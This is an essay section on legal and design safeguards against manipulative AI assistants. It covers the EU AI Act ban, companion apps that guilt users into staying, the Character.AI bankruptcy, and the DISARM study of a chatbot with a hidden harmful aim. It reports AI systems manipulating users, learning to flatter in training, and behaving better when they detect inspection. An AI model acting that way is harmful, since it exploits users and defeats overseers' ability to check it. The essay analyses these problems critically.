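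## Whether law and design can keep people in control

The businesswoman could hardly have protected herself from the assistant that made her want six branches, because she couldn't see what it left out and she liked the result. For people in her position to stay in control, lawmakers and engineers will have to help protect them.

Optimists think the danger lies in who controls the technology, and that better rules or better owners would remove it. They have to show that safeguards can work for hundreds of millions of users, against companies with money at stake. Critics who think the danger lies in the technology itself have to show that dependence defeats the safeguards, because people who rely on a system all day will click past its warnings and won't complain or leave. Showing that a safeguard might fail isn't enough, since imperfect safeguards such as seat belts can still be useful.

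### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Guidelines from the European Commission explain its purpose in terms that Kant would have recognised, as preventing AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The ban applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
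2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and so lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
4. Her decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the decision, and the decision to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this as a fifth condition.

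Subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice, and deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative", a misleading phrase because no human has to intend the manipulation. According to the Commission, a system can qualify if it learned to manipulate from its training data or from training on human feedback, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't resist. The law therefore doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, although some philosophers do.

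To apply the condition about behaviour, authorities normally consider how the system affects the average member of the group exposed to it, a standard that comes from consumer law. If the manipulation is personalised, they can consider a particular individual instead. That is sensible, because a system that exploits two customers in a hundred may do the average customer no harm.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Most everyday manipulation won't cause significant harm. An assistant that hides cheaper rivals manipulates its user on almost any philosophical account, but if this costs her ten pounds a month, the ban probably doesn't apply. Consumer law is more promising because it can apply to practices that are likely to distort a customer's decision, even if they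 don't cause significant harm.

The harm condition also limits what the ban protects. The happy slave would have no case, and the businesswoman may have none if her six branches prosper, even if the company designed her ambition. She would have suffered the kind of harm the ban requires if the branches failed and she lost her savings.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities investigate, and anyone may complain to them. Because the fines are so high, the Commission's non-binding guidelines recommend reading the ban narrowly.

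In another post in its series, the Future of Privacy Forum calls enforcement fragmented and decentralised, and no authority had announced a case by early 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the rules' first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of customers. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announces that the Act now also bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Such images are much easier to recognise than manipulation. The manipulation ban may still deter companies, but no decided case yet shows what it forbids.

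### A companion that makes its user feel guilty

De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps often respond to a user's goodbye with an emotional appeal to stay. For example, when a lonely man says goodnight, an app might reply that it will be miserable without him, and he might stay for another twenty minutes.

The app is on the market, so the first condition holds. The technique is not subliminal, because the man can read the message. It is probably manipulative in the Commission's sense, since it exploits his sympathy to stop him doing what he had decided to do. It may also be deceptive if the app has no feelings for him to hurt. The company can't excuse itself by saying that the app learned the habit during training, unless it took precautions.

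Distortion is harder to prove. The man stayed when he had meant to leave, but he may have known what the app was doing. Many participants in the companion experiments recognized the tactics and stayed anyway. The company would argue that their ability to decide was intact. An investigator could answer that the ban covers influence people can't resist, but would then need evidence that this man couldn't resist it.

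Twenty lost minutes are not significant harm. But Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time, and one of the Commission's examples is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and risks driving them to suicide. If the man has given up his friends and most of his sleep after a year of such evenings, the case becomes strong. The investigator would still have to show that the app contributed to his isolation, since people who are already isolated may be more likely to use such apps.

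The outcome therefore depends on the pattern rather than any single message. A child's case would be easier because Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, without requiring proof that the system impaired an informed decision. Loneliness isn't on that list, so the man would have to rely on the general ban.

*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) describes three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI systems could use, and proposes revisions that would make the ban in Article 5 more protective. The list of techniques would help investigators with the second condition. In the companion's case, though, the main difficulty is proving distortion and harm, and much of the evidence is in the company's records.

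### Rights over one's own mind

In a 2025 book on manipulation, Cass Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by governments or companies. He is wary of turning all of that right into law, because a general ban would be vague and cover too much, and the law doesn't even forbid lying in general. He compares the worst cases of manipulation to theft, and he would have the law start with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel.

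Regulators can already win cases of this kind. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The wrong was clear without a theory of manipulation. But the comparison with theft works best when people lose something measurable, such as a monthly fee, and is less helpful to someone who has lost an old ambition and gained a new one.

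A right to mental integrity might cover her. Most legal systems protect the body from interference without consent, so a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him even if he recovers. Thomas Douglas, who defends a limited form of moral enhancement, and his colleague Lisa Forsberg distinguish three arguments for a similar right over the mind. The first relies on intuitions about cases in which interfering with someone's mind seems wrong in its own right. The second is that anyone who accepts a right over the body must, to be consistent, accept the case for one over the mind. The third is that new technology has made such a right necessary.

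This right has a large advantage over the European ban because it doesn't require harm. A company that secretly used an implant to lift the businesswoman's mood would violate it even if she felt better than ever. But it is hard to decide what counts as interference, since every conversation changes the mind a little. If the right excluded influence that works through reasons, the dispute about what it means to bypass someone's reason would return. The right is therefore much easier to apply to an electrode than to an assistant's advice.

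UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. It also calls for better regulation of products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The recommendation doesn't bind governments, but campaigners can cite it as a standard when lobbying them.

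In 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, who had promoted the amendment as a senator, later bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity, made by the American company Emotiv. The company kept his recordings, but he couldn't access them without a paid account. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the product.

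The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, but the plaintiff had helped write the law, and the case dealt only with his recordings. Singling out brain data may also be a mistake. A consumer headset picks up coarse signals through the scalp, whereas the businesswoman's assistant has years of letters about her money and her sister. A law that protected only the headset's recordings would leave the more revealing letters unprotected.

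### Intimate records in a bankruptcy

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played friends, therapists and lovers. When consumer groups tested one that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes this assurance from a court filing by American states. The company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and was selling its assets, including users' conversations.

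State attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts on Character.AI, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge required it to name the investment firm Octave Advisors. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the opening offer of $10 million depended on a court order that would move the chats without asking users again, and that the promises about their privacy would end when the sale closed.

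Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. American bankruptcy courts can appoint an ombudsman to advise on such disputes, as one did when the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged Character.AI to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

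Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that it is selling to a data buyer. It says users' information will move with the platform so they can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The accounts and data of under-18s will not move. The court still had to approve the sale, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

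The company has a point about continuity. Rita Leggett lost her brain implant because nobody rescued the firm that made it, and some Character.AI users would presumably grieve if their companions vanished. But users who would rather have their confessions deleted have an equally good claim. The obvious solution is to ask each adult user whether to move or delete their records. This is hard to achieve in a bankruptcy because it would probably lower the sale price, and the court must also consider the company's creditors. Deleting the chats would not remove whatever the company's models had already learned from them.

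The buyer has promised to keep up the platform's safety and privacy standards, and there is no evidence that it plans to manipulate anyone. Yet customers who told the original company their secrets will depend on the buyer's good will. The exclusion of minors suggests that public pressure can win concessions even at that late stage, but for adults, a contract with the original company was a weak safeguard.

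### Assistants that work for their users

Engineers could prevent some of these problems by designing products that leave the company with less to sell. If the businesswoman ran the assistant on her own computer, her letters would stay there, and nobody could change the assistant unless she installed an update. This would reduce the company's power over her, which is the kind of power that concerns Philip Pettit. The advice could still be dishonest, because a model that learned to flatter during training would also flatter her on her own computer. She would also have to maintain the assistant herself. Local control is harder still with an implant. When the threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain slipped, he needed Neuralink's engineers to change the software.

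Another approach is to require loyalty. A lawyer may not advise a client to settle a case because settling is convenient for the lawyer, and several legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, have proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data. Under a strict duty of loyalty, an assistant that hid its maker's rivals from users would break the law even if the users lost very little. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company earns more when its users stay longer, it can't fully serve both users and shareholders. The objection is strongest against companies that make their money from advertising. It is weaker against those that charge for advice, although they can have conflicts of interest too, as when the businesswoman's assistant had a more expensive subscription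 to sell.

Even a loyal assistant would need to know whether to serve her old wish for a small firm or her new one for six branches. A good lawyer follows a client's present instructions but reminds her of what she used to say. An assistant could do the same by keeping a record of her earlier aims and raising them before she signs a lease. That would give her some of the evidence she needs to decide for herself.

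Regulators could also limit training for engagement, for example by forbidding companies to reward a model for longer conversations. Inspecting a training goal is easier than judging millions of chats. But the rule would also have to cover how companies choose which version to release. Meta trained its chat characters only on the next reply, and engagement shaped them partly through engineers' comparisons of different versions.

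The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. An AI companion might therefore politely let an inspector end a conversation but make customers feel guilty for leaving. The Commission lists such behaviour as an example of a deceptive technique. To detect it, inspectors would need records of real conversations, which many users would not want them to read.

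### A tool that exposes manipulation

Users might need less protection if they could see manipulation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested an interface designed to show it to them. They recruited 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky investments. Each participant chose a topic they had said they were unsure about, exchanged messages with the chatbot, sending seven to ten, and rated a belief about the topic from 0 to 100 before and after.

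The chat looked ordinary for 250 people, while the other 238 used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice told DISARM users that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply named the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social), and a summary kept count. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might work on them and which hidden aim it might serve.

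People in the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The DISARM group also thought the chatbot was less ethical and its advice more biased, but about 40% of their messages showed no resistance and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. They more often argued with what it said or asked for something more specific.

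This large effect is evidence against the idea that people are helpless when an AI system tries to steer them. But the tags were accurate because Smith and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to plan its tactics before each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. DISARM could not rely on such a plan outside the experiment. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an automatic classifier's labels hardly matched theirs.

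A law could require companies to disclose the instructions they give their AI assistants. This would expose instructions to manipulate customers, which a company would be unlikely to publish voluntarily. It would not reveal a habit of manipulation that an assistant had picked up in training without the company intending it.

The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them suspicious of all advice. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and summary together, so a plain warning might have worked nearly as well. Each person used the interface only once, but the businesswoman would see it every day, and people learn to ignore warnings they see that often. Critics who say dependence defeats safeguards would expect the effect to fade, and a study lasting several months could test this.

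### Public access and democratic control

James Hughes thinks the political system matters more than any one device. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) and later writing, he set out a programme he calls technoprogressive. Public agencies would test enhancements for safety, public health systems would make them available to everyone, and democratic governments would regulate the companies. Fewer people would then have to accept a company's terms because they couldn't afford an alternative, and voters would have some say over how the technology worked. Leo XIV's encyclical also demands public debate over the values in AI, though his own values are very different from Hughes's.

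Critics doubt that anyone can put this programme into practice. Thomas expects competition between companies and between states to defeat it. Some evidence comes from California, which passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. An early version would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that requirement. Among other things, the final law requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children regularly to take a break.

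The history of medicine is more encouraging. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the United States began to require proof that drugs were effective as well as safe. The rule passed and has lasted, even though drug companies were rich and patients depended on them. In 1976 Congress imposed a similar requirement on high-risk medical devices, which is why Neuralink needs its pivotal trial.

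But thalidomide caused injuries that anyone could see. If assistants slowly changed what their users cared about, there might never be a scandal on that scale, and satisfied users might oppose the regulators. Hughes's agencies would have to look for such changes, for instance by asking families whether an implant had changed the patient. Medical regulators already ask whether a device harms or helps patients, and could add this question without a new theory of the self.

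Public control also has dangers. A government that supplied everyone's assistant would hold everyone's letters, and Lewis's warning about the power of majorities would apply to it. Hughes's programme would be safer if the state paid for and inspected assistants run by several independent organisations. That would cost more, but no single owner, public or private, could then change the advice given to the whole population.

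### Whether the law needs only the clear cases

Any rule strict enough to stop manipulation might also stop influence that people welcome. A ban on emotional appeals would prevent an AI assistant from comforting a widower, and a ban on changing preferences would prevent it from teaching anyone to love string quartets. Therapists, teachers and friends all influence people in ways that some philosophers would call manipulative.

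The usual reply is that the law only has to cover the clear cases. Courts punish fraud without defining honesty, and they leave most white lies alone. The AI Act takes this approach. Recital 29 exempts ordinary lawful advertising, as well as psychological treatment that meets medical standards and has the patient's consent. The Future of Privacy Forum says that a system may also appeal to people's emotions if it does so openly and gives accurate information. In one of the Commission's examples, a music service may detect listeners' moods and choose songs to match, as long as it avoids playing them too much depressing music.

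The reply answers the objection but concedes much to the critics. They most fear a slow, agreeable change made up of thousands of suggestions, each of which would look harmless to a judge. A law confined to clear cases will cover the hidden fee and the AI companion that ruins a lonely man's life, but it will probably miss gradual changes to the businesswoman's ambition.

In such cases, lawmakers could regulate the power companies have over users instead of their attempts to influence them. They could forbid a company to sell through an assistant that gives advice, require it to announce changes in the assistant's instructions, and let independent researchers study the effects. Courts could enforce these rules without deciding whether a particular remark was manipulative. Lawmakers could also make it easier for users to leave an assistant. European data-protection law already lets people take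 the data they have supplied with them, though it probably doesn't cover everything a company has inferred about them. If it did, an assistant could no longer truthfully tell a departing customer that everything it had learned about her would be lost.

Making it easier to leave an AI assistant would help people who want to leave, and the threat of losing them would restrain companies a little, which would also benefit other users. It would do less for someone who has come to like where the assistant has led her, because she would have no reason to leave until she heard from someone else.
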